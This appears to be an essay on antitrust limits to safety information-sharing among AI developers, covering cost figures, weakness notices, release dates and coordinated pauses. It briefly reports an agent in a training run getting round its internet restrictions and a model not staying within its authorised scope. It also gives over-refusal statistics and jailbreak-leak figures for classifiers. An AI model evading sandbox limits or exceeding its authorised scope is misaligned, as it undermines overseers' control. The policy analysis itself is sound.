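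The two sides settled that October after eight months of negotiation. A grand jury had earlier investigated for 18 months without charging anyone. Several states, counties and cities tried to intervene, hoping to claim damages, and some wanted the companies to admit liability. The companies refused, and the court approved the settlement without an admission. The plaintiffs in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, a later set of private lawsuits, conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. As evidence that carmakers held back cleaner technology, the case is therefore much weaker than the European one.

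The settlement's terms were stricter than the Commission's letter. According to a summary published with Curtis's order in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981), they prohibited the companies from sharing confidential emission-control technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) relaxed the terms to allow lawful joint research, but still banned agreements to delay installing devices or to restrict each company's choice of installation dates.

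The 1969 ban on sharing technology seems to contradict the idea that methods are safe to share. Part of the explanation is a 1955 agreement that let the carmakers use each other's patents on pollution controls without paying. A company that must hand every invention to its rivals gains little by inventing. The 1982 judgment did not ban such agreements, but it required the companies to send the Justice Department a copy of any that covered patents they acquired later, and of any agreement that restricted publicity about research.

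The judgment lists hundreds of technical reports that the companies had prepared or exchanged under the 1955 agreement. Many are about methods, such as measuring nitric oxide or correcting for humidity. But on 17 December 1968, American Motors, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and International Harvester presented papers on their emission controls for 1970 models. The titles show how a committee that meets to discuss measurements can end up discussing next year's products, though they do not prove that anyone broke the law.

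### Methods and settings in AI safeguards

Two companies that use the same classifier still have to choose how strict to make it, which is a decision about the product. Suppose the classifier blocks 98 percent of dangerous requests and 1 percent of harmless ones at a strict setting, and 90 percent and 0.1 percent at a loose setting. A company that receives 100 million harmless requests a day would block a million of them at the strict setting and 100,000 at the loose one.

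Suppose a stricter safeguard costs each company $10 million a year. If only one adopts it, banks and hospitals that worry about safety move $25 million a year of business to that company. If both adopt it, no business moves.

Neither company knows the other's plans. If B does nothing, A gains $15 million by adopting the safeguard. If B adopts it, A loses $10 million by adopting it too, or $25 million by doing nothing. A therefore adopts it either way, and so does B, so customers get stronger safeguards from both.

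If A and B tell each other their plans months ahead, A knows that B will match any improvement on the day it launches, because losing $10 million is better than losing $25 million. A would spend $10 million and win no customers, so it drops the plan. B drops its own plan for the same reason. The exchange has removed the incentive to do better, even though neither has promised anything.

Sharing a method can have the opposite effect. If A explains a technique that cuts the safeguard's cost from $10 million to $4 million, a company that adopts it alone gains $21 million instead of $15 million. The shared technique raises the level of protection that even the less careful company can easily provide, and both companies still have a reason to exceed that level.

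This works for techniques that already exist. If A had promised to give B every future improvement immediately, B could match each one and A would have no commercial reason to pay for the research. The 1955 patent agreement created the same problem. Sharing one finished technique is therefore safer than promising to share all later improvements.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

Publishing a classifier's threshold may help abusers stay just below it, whereas publishing the size of an AdBlue tank does not make the tank work less well. Developers therefore have a good safety reason to keep thresholds from the public. Because of that secrecy, a rival who learned a threshold privately would gain information it could not easily find elsewhere.

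AI developers have a better reason to want a common minimum than the carmakers had to want a common tank. A dirty car adds only its own pollution, but a model with weak safeguards attracts abusers that other developers have turned away. Zhipu, for example, switched from Anthropic's Fable to models it thought less protected. The Commission's department accepted joint specifications that set a minimum and left each company free to go further, and a minimum for safeguards could do the same. It would still raise legal questions if it excluded smaller developers or set out what every developer would do above the minimum.

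Carmakers had to meet a numerical limit on nitrogen oxides, so it was clear what counted as doing better than the law required. California's SB 53 doesn't specify what percentage of dangerous requests a classifier must block. If the leading developers agreed on a percentage, they would be setting the minimum themselves, and they might easily treat it as the maximum too.

Customers also want different things from a safeguard. A school may want a model that refuses more, while a security firm wants one that refuses less. The carmakers' signals reduced the pressure to clean exhaust better, but exchanging information could also reduce the pressure on AI developers to stop blocking legitimate work. Anthropic is trying to serve some of these customers with its three access tiers, and it might not have hurried if it had known that no rival was planning anything similar.

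Carmakers choose a tank years before the car goes on sale, whereas a developer can change a threshold in an afternoon. Information about a threshold therefore goes out of date faster, but a rival can also match a change faster. In the example of A and B, quick matching removed the incentive to improve.

### Notices about weaknesses

A weakness notice warns other developers that a safeguard has a flaw. It can be very short, stating what kind of harm the flaw allows, which models it affects and when a fix is due. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers such flaws.

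Like the security alerts the US agencies accepted in 2014, these notices describe a technical problem rather than a company's business. Commercial information can still end up in any part of a notice.

The list of affected models may name an unreleased one. Even if all the models have been released, a flaw that affects two of A's models but not a third may lead B to guess that the first two share a classifier or some training data. Other developers mostly need to know what type of model to check, so A can leave out the names unless B uses one of the models in its own products.

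The date of a planned safeguard fix may reveal a product launch. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it planned to introduce new cybersecurity safeguards with "an upcoming Claude Opus model". The announcement was public, so both customers and rivals could read it. If Anthropic had told only its rivals, it would have given them private notice of a new product.

A can avoid this by asking others to keep the flaw confidential until a certain date instead of saying when the fix will arrive. Security researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days before they publish. If A uses a standard period like this, B learns little about A's schedule.

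Companies must not turn that date into an agreement about when to fix the flaw. If the fix would annoy customers by blocking harmless requests more often, and A and B agree that neither will install it before September, their agreement would closely resemble the ones on installation dates that the smog settlement banned. They can agree to keep the details secret until September if each remains free to fix its own model at any time.

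The side effects of a fix can also be sensitive. Suppose developer A tells its competitor B on 1 May that an emergency filter will block most questions about laboratory equipment until 20 May. B's sales staff would have almost three weeks to try to win over A's biotech customers. The exact success rate of an attack is sensitive too because it shows how strong A's safeguards are, and B usually needs to know only that the flaw is serious.

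B can report a flaw in A's model to A at much lower risk. B may have found the flaw through access that any customer can buy, and its report need not mention B's own models. OpenAI and Anthropic did much the same when they tested each other's public models in 2025.

Developers sometimes want to prove that they knew of a flaw without describing it. Anthropic did this for flaws in other companies' software by publishing a hash of the details and promising to reveal the text after a fix. Anyone can then hash the revealed text and check that it matches the published hash. If the text is short, someone could discover it early by hashing guesses, as with e-mail addresses, so the developer should add random characters before hashing it.

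### Project Glasswing and the companies outside it

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave 11 partners access to its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The partners included Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Within weeks, the project drew the objection that sharing knowledge within a closed group puts the companies outside it at a disadvantage.

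Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket that the project may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The partners agreed to share information and best practices where they could. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser while competing browser makers could not, and small security firms lacked an advantage that CrowdStrike had. If the model later became widely available, the outsiders' products might be easier to attack. Singh adds that OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were not members and that it was unclear how Anthropic had chosen the members. She suggests asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it says whether it intends to challenge a plan. The Department quickly issued several for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

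The objection is weaker when applied to access. Anthropic owns the model and may generally choose its customers. To show an illegal boycott, an outsider would need evidence that the partners had agreed with Anthropic or each other to keep it out, and Singh offers none. Her warning about the best practices that the partners share among themselves is more convincing, since these could become an industry standard that outsiders had no part in writing.

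Anthropic's main reply is that a wider release would have helped attackers before defenders were ready. Many of the benefits also went to outsiders. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video program FFmpeg, and their maintainers fixed both for all users. The project's first update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Checking, reporting and fixing them had become slower than finding them, so giving more companies access would not by itself have made software safe sooner.

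Anthropic also expanded the project in June, adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said it chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, which partly answers the question about its criteria. Other security professionals can apply for its most capable models through a programme it expanded in October. But a company that first got access in October had waited six months, a long time if a competitor was already fixing its own software.

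Google's role raises a different problem because Google competes directly with Anthropic. Anthropic let it use an unreleased model, and Google's security staff almost certainly noticed how well the model wrote code. Anthropic made much of this public at launch by publishing test results and a system card, but many partners had already used the model for several weeks. If Google was one of them, it learned about a competitor's product before the public did.

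Members of a closed circle could help outsiders by publishing their methods for checking and fixing flaws as soon as it is safe, while sharing the details of unfixed flaws only with the people who can repair them. This would resemble the 1982 smog judgment, which ordered the carmakers to license their older pollution-control patents free of charge to anyone who asked, and their association to give its technical reports to the Environmental Protection Agency.

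## Safety spending, staffing and the cost of safeguards

Cost is among the most sensitive subjects rivals can discuss, because a rival that knows a company's costs knows roughly how far the company can cut its prices before it loses money on every sale. Yet developers have a good reason to compare what their safeguards cost. A developer that expects a classifier to add 25 percent to its computing bill may decide not to use one, but might change its mind if it learned that a rival's classifier adds 1 percent.

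Safety budgets are the money and computing power that a developer spends on research, testing and monitoring. Staff costs are mainly salaries, bonuses and company shares. Safeguards also reduce the product's performance by slowing answers, using extra computation and causing refusals of harmless requests.

Research budgets and classifier costs affect prices differently. A research budget stays the same whether the developer serves one million customers or ten million, so it hardly changes the lowest price worth accepting for one more contract. A classifier runs on every request, so its cost is part of that lowest price. A rival's sales staff would therefore learn more from a classifier's cost per request than from a much larger annual research budget.

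### The early measurement

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built Anthropic's first classifiers of this type from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that the classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running Sonnet. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

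The researchers calculated the classifiers' added cost from Anthropic's public price list. In 1,000 real exchanges, the average request was about 19,323 tokens and the average answer about 607. At the time, Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens for requests to Sonnet and $15 per million for its answers, so an average exchange cost 6.7 cents. Two classifiers, one reading the request and the other the answer, added 1.6 cents at Haiku's price of $0.80 per million tokens, or about 24 percent. A rival with the price list could do the same calculation, so the published percentage doesn't reveal what Anthropic pays to run either model.

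The 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals is imprecise because it amounts to only 19 of 5,000 conversations. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, the subject these classifiers screened.

Refusal rates depend heavily on how cautious the developer chooses to be. Sharma and colleagues tuned an earlier prototype to stop as many attacks as possible, and it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. An improved version, whose rules covered other weapons as well as chemical ones, refused about 1.74 percent.

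The classifier that reads answers scores each token as the model writes it, so the user doesn't have to wait for a check of the whole answer. But the user may see the beginning of a dangerous answer before the classifier stops it. In a test on 10,000 answers to attempted jailbreaks, 117 gave away harmful information in this way.

### Cheaper safeguards in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper way to run Anthropic's classifiers, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In one version, the small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed on about 10 percent of the traffic. That system would cost about 43 percent as much as checking every exchange with the large classifier (33 percent for the small classifier plus 10 percent for the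 large one).

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the guarded model already produces while it writes. In an example using Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe forwarded about 5.5 percent of traffic.

The table compares four systems that the researchers tested and shows how much computing each one used relative to the oldest. A flaw counts if it let an attacker get detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

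| System | Relative computing cost | Serious flaws per million attack attempts | Requests refused per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 7.3 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because the last system's flaw rate is based on a single flaw in about 198,000 attempts. Its refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026, during which the classifiers recorded what they would have blocked.

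Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added computing cost at roughly 1 percent, down from 23.7 percent. Part of this difference may come from the choice of model, because the new figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4, which cost customers five times as much as the Sonnet model in the 2025 test. At list prices, the old classifiers would have added only about 5 percent to the cost of Opus 4. The 87 percent drop in refusals that the summary reports is also measured against the 2025 figure. The oldest system in the table already refused far fewer requests than the 2025 figure, and the drop from 7.3 to 5.0 is about a third.

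*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports similar savings at Google in detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. According to the paper, using a second, comparably capable model to check every conversation could double the cost of serving the original model. The probes performed about as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model at less than a ten-thousandth of its cost. A system that consulted Flash only when the probe was unsure beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though some of these comparisons have wide margins of error. Google now uses such probes in its products, but the probes did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

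These figures come from the developers, but outsiders can measure refusals. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether Claude models would screen biological sequences, some of which encode toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 82.8 percent of the toxins and 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4 percent of the toxins but only 6.6 percent of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost nothing and let every toxin through.

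Haiku's record shows that a low refusal rate for harmless requests means little without the refusal rate for dangerous ones. The test also covered a far more sensitive subject than ordinary traffic, so its figures do not contradict Anthropic's 0.05 percent. Anyone with access to a released model can run such a test, which is the main point for competition law. A developer therefore reveals much less by telling a rival how often a model on sale refuses harmless requests than by sharing the same figure for its next model.

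### From a percentage to a serving cost

Anthropic and Google both published costs as ratios, which are usually enough for another developer to decide whether it can afford a safeguard. If developer A tells developer B that A's classifier adds 5 percent to the cost of serving customers, B learns that the classifier is cheap, but not how many dollars A spends.

If A adds that the classifier costs $0.10 per million tokens, B can divide $0.10 by 0.05 and learn that A spends $2.00 per million tokens on serving its model, or $2.10 with the classifier. If A's public price is $5.00, A has $2.90 left for research, staff and profit.

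Suppose a hospital group asks both companies for their best price. B's cost is $1.60 per million tokens. Without A's figures, B might have offered $1.80 to be fairly sure of winning. With them, B can offer $2.05, knowing that A would lose money by matching it, and the hospitals pay 25 cents more.

Rounding protects A only a little. If "5 percent" could mean 4.5 to 5.5 percent and "$0.10" could mean 9.5 to 10.5 cents, A's cost without the classifier is between $1.73 and $2.33, so B would still know that A makes a large profit at $5.00.

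A also has to consider which percentages it has already published. If it has published that a classifier adds about 1 percent to a model's computing cost, a rival that privately learns the classifier's cost in dollars can multiply it by 100 to estimate the model's. Sharma and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it uses list prices. Anyone who combines their percentage with the classifier's price learns only the price of Sonnet, which was already public.

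The extra computation a safeguard needs can also reveal information about a company's capacity. A safeguard that needs 23.7 percent more computation per request reduces the number of requests the same chips can handle by about 19 percent. If A is short of chips and tells B that it will install such a safeguard in May, B can guess that A will have trouble taking on new customers that month. An overhead of 1 percent would have too small an effect to matter.

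Sharing even a bare percentage carries some legal risk. The bill from Schiff and Banks does not protect exchanges of "price or cost information" and does not define cost, so a careful lawyer might prefer to publish the percentage rather than send it directly to rivals.

### Developers as rival employers

Developers also compete for staff. Suppose A pays a safety researcher $900,000 a year. B wants to hire her and, not knowing her salary, would offer $1.3 million. If A has told B what it pays, B can offer $1 million instead, and she earns $300,000 a year less. If B knows when A pays retention bonuses, which reward people for staying, it could also use that date to decide when to call her colleagues.

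The *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers*, published by the US Department of Justice (DOJ) and the FTC in January 2025, warn that exchanging sensitive information about pay or other terms of employment may be illegal if it harms competition or is likely to, even if nobody intended that. The same applies to exchanges made through a consultant or an algorithm. In one example, the DOJ accused poultry processors of sharing information about their plant workers' current and future wages, both directly and through a data company. In another, from 1994, it accused a Utah society of hospital personnel managers of keeping nurses' wages low by exchanging information about them. Both cases settled, so they are better evidence of what the government will sue over than of how a court would rule.

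According to the guidelines, companies can compete for workers even if they sell different things. This matters for safety exchanges because outside evaluators such as METR hire from the same small group of researchers as the developers. If METR compared salaries with a developer, the two would be doing so as competitors for workers, even though METR sells no competing model.

Agreements about hiring are legally riskier than exchanges of information. The DOJ may bring criminal charges against companies that fix wages or agree not to recruit each other's staff, and even a promise not to make unsolicited calls to those staff can count as such an agreement. Google was one of six technology companies that settled a civil case about such promises in 2010. Two developers with a joint safety project might be tempted to promise not to hire each other's researchers. Under the guidelines, a court may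 need to look more closely at the effects of that promise if it is a minor part of a genuine collaboration and reasonably necessary for it.

The Schiff–Banks bill would protect companies that lend each other personnel for a security purpose. They could lend staff without discussing pay if each company kept paying its own people.

### Whether the 2025 guidelines still apply

The guidelines appeared four days before a change of administration. Kozol's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* reports that the FTC approved them by three votes to two, whereas all five commissioners had supported the 2016 guidance they replaced. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the new guidelines.

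Ferguson mainly objected to an outgoing administration issuing new guidance. In his *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, he agreed that antitrust law protects employees and that such guidance can be useful. As chairman, he later ordered FTC staff to focus on harm to workers, and Weil's *Labor Harms Remain a Focus for Trump's Antitrust Enforcers* notes that parts of this order match the guidelines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini still described the guidelines in its preview of 2026 enforcement.

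The guidelines therefore seem to remain in effect, though the agencies may change their approach. In their February 2026 inquiry into collaboration between competitors, the agencies also ask about cooperation on labour, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). If the agencies withdrew the guidelines, which are not legally binding, the statutes and court decisions behind them would still apply.

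The rules on pay surveys are also less clear than they were. The 2016 guidance said that exchanges could be lawful if they met safe harbor conditions, but the agencies withdrew those in 2023, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ and FTC Issue Antitrust Employment Law Guidelines* (2025). The conditions required an independent body to run the survey, data more than three months old, and at least five participants, none of which supplied more than 25 percent of any figure. A survey of safety staff at five frontier developers could have failed the last condition if one developer employed more than a quarter of the staff covered.

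### Whether a headcount is safe to share

The guidelines do not mention headcount in their section on exchanging information, but their general warning covers any exchange that harms competition for workers. Whether that includes sharing headcount depends on how a rival employer could use it.

| Staff figure | What a rival employer could learn | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, bonuses and retention terms | What it must offer, and when | None |
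| Hiring plans | Which skills the developer will soon need | None |
| Headcount by team | Which projects are growing or losing people | One total for all safety work |
| Total safety headcount | Roughly how large the effort is | Last year's total, published |
| Safety staff as a percentage | How much priority safety gets | The same, with a definition of safety staff |

An old total for safety staff is usually harmless, since anyone can estimate the number from profiles on professional networking sites. It reveals more when combined with other figures. If company A says that its 120 safety staff make up 4 percent of its workforce, competitors can work out that it employs 3,000 people. If it adds that it spends $60 million a year on safety staff pay, they can also work out that the average is $500,000 each.

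Repeated disclosures can even reveal one person's pay. Suppose a lab's safety team has 60 people and a yearly pay bill of $30 million in March, and 61 people and $32 million in April. If nobody else's pay has changed, the new recruit costs about $2 million a year. If a rival reads in the news who joined the team that month, it knows what it would have to offer to hire that person away.

A percentage on its own is safer to disclose than a headcount because it reveals neither the size of the company nor anyone's pay. It is also easier to manipulate. With the same workforce, a developer could report 4 percent by counting only the people who study dangerous behaviour, or 20 percent by including its security engineers and the staff who review banned accounts.

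### Checking promises about safety spending

Without comparable figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is keeping a promise about safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the research team, Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received that much. OpenAI had published no running total that outsiders could use to check the report.

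The promise would have been hard to check even with a total. It covered a share of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by a particular date, not of everything it would use later. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 percent of the new total. A rival's promise of 5 percent of each year's computing power sounds weaker, but the rival might soon be devoting a larger share.

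Developers could make their promises comparable by agreeing on definitions. They would have to decide whether safety spending includes refusal training, which also improves the product, and whether the total includes rented chips. They can settle these questions without telling each other what they spend. Each could then publish its percentage once a year, so that customers, employees and rivals saw it at the same time. As with a promise to pause, an auditor could check the exact accounts and report only whether the developer had kept its promise.

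### When a common figure becomes a ceiling

The argument against sharing spending figures is that developers may come to treat a common figure as enough. Suppose three developers of equal size devote 8, 5 and 3 percent of their computing power to safety, an average of 5.3 percent. If they compare figures and agree that 5 percent is a responsible level, the lowest rises from 3 to 5, and the highest, which now has an excuse to save money, falls from 8 to 5. The average drops to 5 percent, even though the agreement sounds like an improvement.

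If the highest spender stayed at 8 percent, the average would rise to 6 percent. Whether that developer stays at 8 percent depends largely on who can see the figures. A bank that knows one developer spends 8 percent and another spends 5 may choose the first, which gives the first a reason to keep spending. If only the developers can see the figures, the highest spender gains no customers from the extra 3 percentage points and knows that its rivals are saving money.

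Nobody has shown that this has happened among AI developers, and they might react differently. Researchers at the company that spends least could use the comparison to demand a bigger budget, and its executives might be embarrassed to come last. But the danger should be taken seriously because the German carmakers, who also had a technical reason to talk, used their private talks about AdBlue tanks to signal that none of them would do more than the law required.

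Agreeing on safety spending is therefore riskier for developers than publishing a figure. Developers who want a minimum would be safer asking a legislature or an independent standards body to set it, with each company free to spend more and to advertise that it does. Each company should also decide for itself how to pay for it, since an agreed "safety fee" of $0.10 per million tokens would be price-fixing.

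## Release dates, evaluation schedules and pauses

Safety staff often have to give outsiders dates, such as when a test starts or when a flaw may become public. A future release date is sensitive in almost any form, because a rival that knows the date can hurry or delay its own launch or change its prices.

Release timing matters because new models earn most of the money. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, an article about the company's stock-market prospectus, reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue. If a model earns most of its revenue in its first 26 weeks, a four-week lead over a rival's matching model covers about 15 percent of that time. Prices also change quickly. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September 2026, two months after OpenAI made a much larger cut.

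### What a rival can do with a date

On 6 May, developer B has a new model that it plans to launch on 1 July, after eight more weeks of safety tests. The table shows how a private message from developer A could change B's plan.

| What A tells B | What B might do | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| A will launch on 10 June | Launch on 3 June, after only four weeks of tests | Users, who get a less tested model |
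| A will launch in the autumn | Keep selling its old model until September | Customers, who wait two months longer |
| A's June launch has slipped | Cancel a discount planned for June | Customers, who pay more |

News of a June launch could make B's model less safe, even if A had a safety reason for sharing the date.

A can reveal its timing to B without naming a day. Suppose it is January and B thinks A is equally likely to launch in any month of the year. If A says that nothing will come out before July, B's estimate of the chance of a launch in each remaining month doubles from one in 12 to one in six, and B can plan the first half of the year without worrying about A. "We are still on schedule" is just as useful to a rival that knows the old schedule. B may also be able to work out a date from test scores or compute figures, as earlier sections showed.

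### Dates that safety work needs

The person who receives a safety message usually needs a different date from the one that would interest a rival's sales staff.

| Reason for sharing a date | What the recipient needs | What reveals the launch | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking an outside evaluator | When testing starts and how long it lasts | The deadline for results | Regular slots, whether or not a model is ready |
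| Agreeing when a flaw may become public | The day secrecy ends | The day a new model fixes it | A standard period, counted from the first report |
| Warning of a dangerous capability | How soon attackers might have it | When A will sell the model | An estimate for the whole industry |
| Giving some users early access | Their own starting date | When everyone else gets access | Individual starting dates only |
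| Announcing a pause | What has stopped, and why | How long it will last and which product it delays | The condition for restarting |

An evaluator needs to know when to have staff ready, but not when the model will be released. The booking can still reveal roughly when that will be. If evaluators usually get a model about two weeks before its release, a rival that hears of a booking for 4 May will expect a release in the second half of the month.

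Developer A could prevent this by booking the first two weeks of every month. If it launches three models a year, it can use the other nine slots to retest models already on sale. A rival that hears of a booking then can't tell whether a launch is coming, because A books every month. The arrangement costs money and uses scarce evaluator time, so a smaller developer might not be able to afford it. An evaluator that works for several developers should also avoid telling one of them why a week is unavailable.

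A warning about a dangerous capability can include a date without naming a product. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay warning that large groups of AI agents might be able to take control of the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Rivals may have suspected he had a model inside Anthropic in mind, but customers could also read the essay and suspect the same.

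Early access is harder to arrange safely, because a software maker that is using a new model to find flaws in its own products wants to know how long it has to fix them. If A promises on 1 April that its partners will have at least 60 days before a wider release, they know that A won't launch before 31 May. This is a problem if a partner also sells AI models, as Google does, but not if it runs a power grid. A could tell a competing partner when its access starts without promising a minimum period, but the partner's engineers would then have to guess how urgent their work was. A could also make the promise only to the partner's security staff and forbid them to pass it on, but this works only if they keep quiet.

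### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in the summer of 2026 and told the public about it. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model would reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) states that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

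Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) disclosed that the company had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after its post, and OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September, so a rival would have been wrong to conclude from these announcements that neither company was about to launch anything. A pause in training does not delay a model that has already finished that stage. The announcements would have been much more useful to rivals if the companies had said which future products the pauses affected.

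OpenAI stopped work again after 20 September, when an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It said it would resume when it was confident of having additional safeguards but gave no end date, so outsiders know what has to change but not when the next model will arrive.

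On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

### The same delay told to three audiences

The effect of such news depends on who hears it first. For example, an insurance company might be deciding in September whether to sign a one-year contract with B or wait for A's October model. B plans to cut its price from $1.2 million to $1 million to persuade the insurer not to wait, but then A cancels the October launch.

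If A tells only B, B can keep its price at $1.2 million because it knows the insurer is waiting in vain. The insurer loses a month and $200,000.

If A tells the public, B may still keep its price, but the insurer understands its position and can ask another developer for an offer, or sign with B for three months instead of a year.

If A tells only the government, B goes ahead with its discount. Officials have no AI contracts to sell, and they can ask whether the fault also affects models that people already use.

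A public statement becomes riskier when it depends on what rivals do. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic said it would expect to pause if its rivals did. The statement was partly addressed to governments, which is a legitimate reason for making it in public, but it comes close to the kind of announcement the European Commission advises against, and an American plaintiff could describe it as an offer. OpenAI's September announcement carried less of this risk because it covered only the company's own work and reasons.

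### Coordinated pausing

A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. According to Yeni Safak, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less cautious competitors. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked all developers in an open letter to pause their training runs for six months. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that the letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures but no developer paused.

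The threshold notices described earlier are part of Alaga and Schuett's 2023 plan for pausing together, the most detailed so far. Felstead summarises it in five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and holds back related research.
3. The other developers receive a notice of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
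4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The notice in step 3 reveals commercial information because it shows that one developer's product is late. The decision to resume does too, because it shows that the product is no longer on hold.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan, and Felstead assesses how each would fare under American antitrust law.

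| Version | What the developers commit to | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to pause | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to commission tests, notify each other and pause | Considerable risk that a court finds it per se illegal |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, whose findings trigger everyone's pause | Still risky, but easier to defend |
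| Legal requirement | Obeying a law that orders the pause | No violation |

A pausing agreement is risky because agreements to limit output are normally per se illegal. Courts sometimes make an exception for an unfamiliar arrangement, or for an industry in which competitors must accept some common limits for the product to exist. College football is the standard example of such an industry, because teams can't play each other without common rules. A developer would find it hard to argue that AI models can't exist without pauses, but it could argue that courts have never seen an agreement like this one.

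Using an auditor gives the developers a slightly better argument that a court should weigh the benefits, provided the tests are objective and the auditor has no discretion over the result. But a failure by A's model would still keep B's model off the market, even though A and B had never signed anything with each other.

Developers might lose even if they persuaded a court to weigh the benefits. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this defence a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought their products, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years in court testing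 this.

OpenAI has promised something similar in its charter, its statement of guiding principles. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but Felstead notes that the other company would presumably have to consent to being helped, and that consent could supply the missing agreement. To apply the clause, OpenAI would also need to know how close a rival was to success, which is the kind of timing information that rivals shouldn't exchange.

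### When a notice becomes an agreement to limit output

Suppose developer A tells developer B that A's model has failed a hacking test, and sends B the test. If A's model is unreleased, the message carries the same commercial risks as any other warning about a capability. B runs the test on its own model, which also fails, and B stops work on that model. In the United States, this would probably count as B's own decision. In Europe, A's message followed by B's pause might count as a concerted practice, especially if A had also told B how long A would pause.

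The notice becomes part of an agreement to limit output if B has promised to stop whenever A's model fails, or if A asks B to stop and B agrees. A's result, rather than B's own, then determines whether B's customers get a new model. Agreeing on a common restart date is equally dangerous, because neither company could win customers by fixing its model first.

The promise does not have to be in writing. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight and asked them to impose the same restrictions on competing cinemas. The distributors complied. The Supreme Court held that they had joined an unlawful conspiracy, even without direct proof that they had agreed with each other, because each knew the plan depended on the others.

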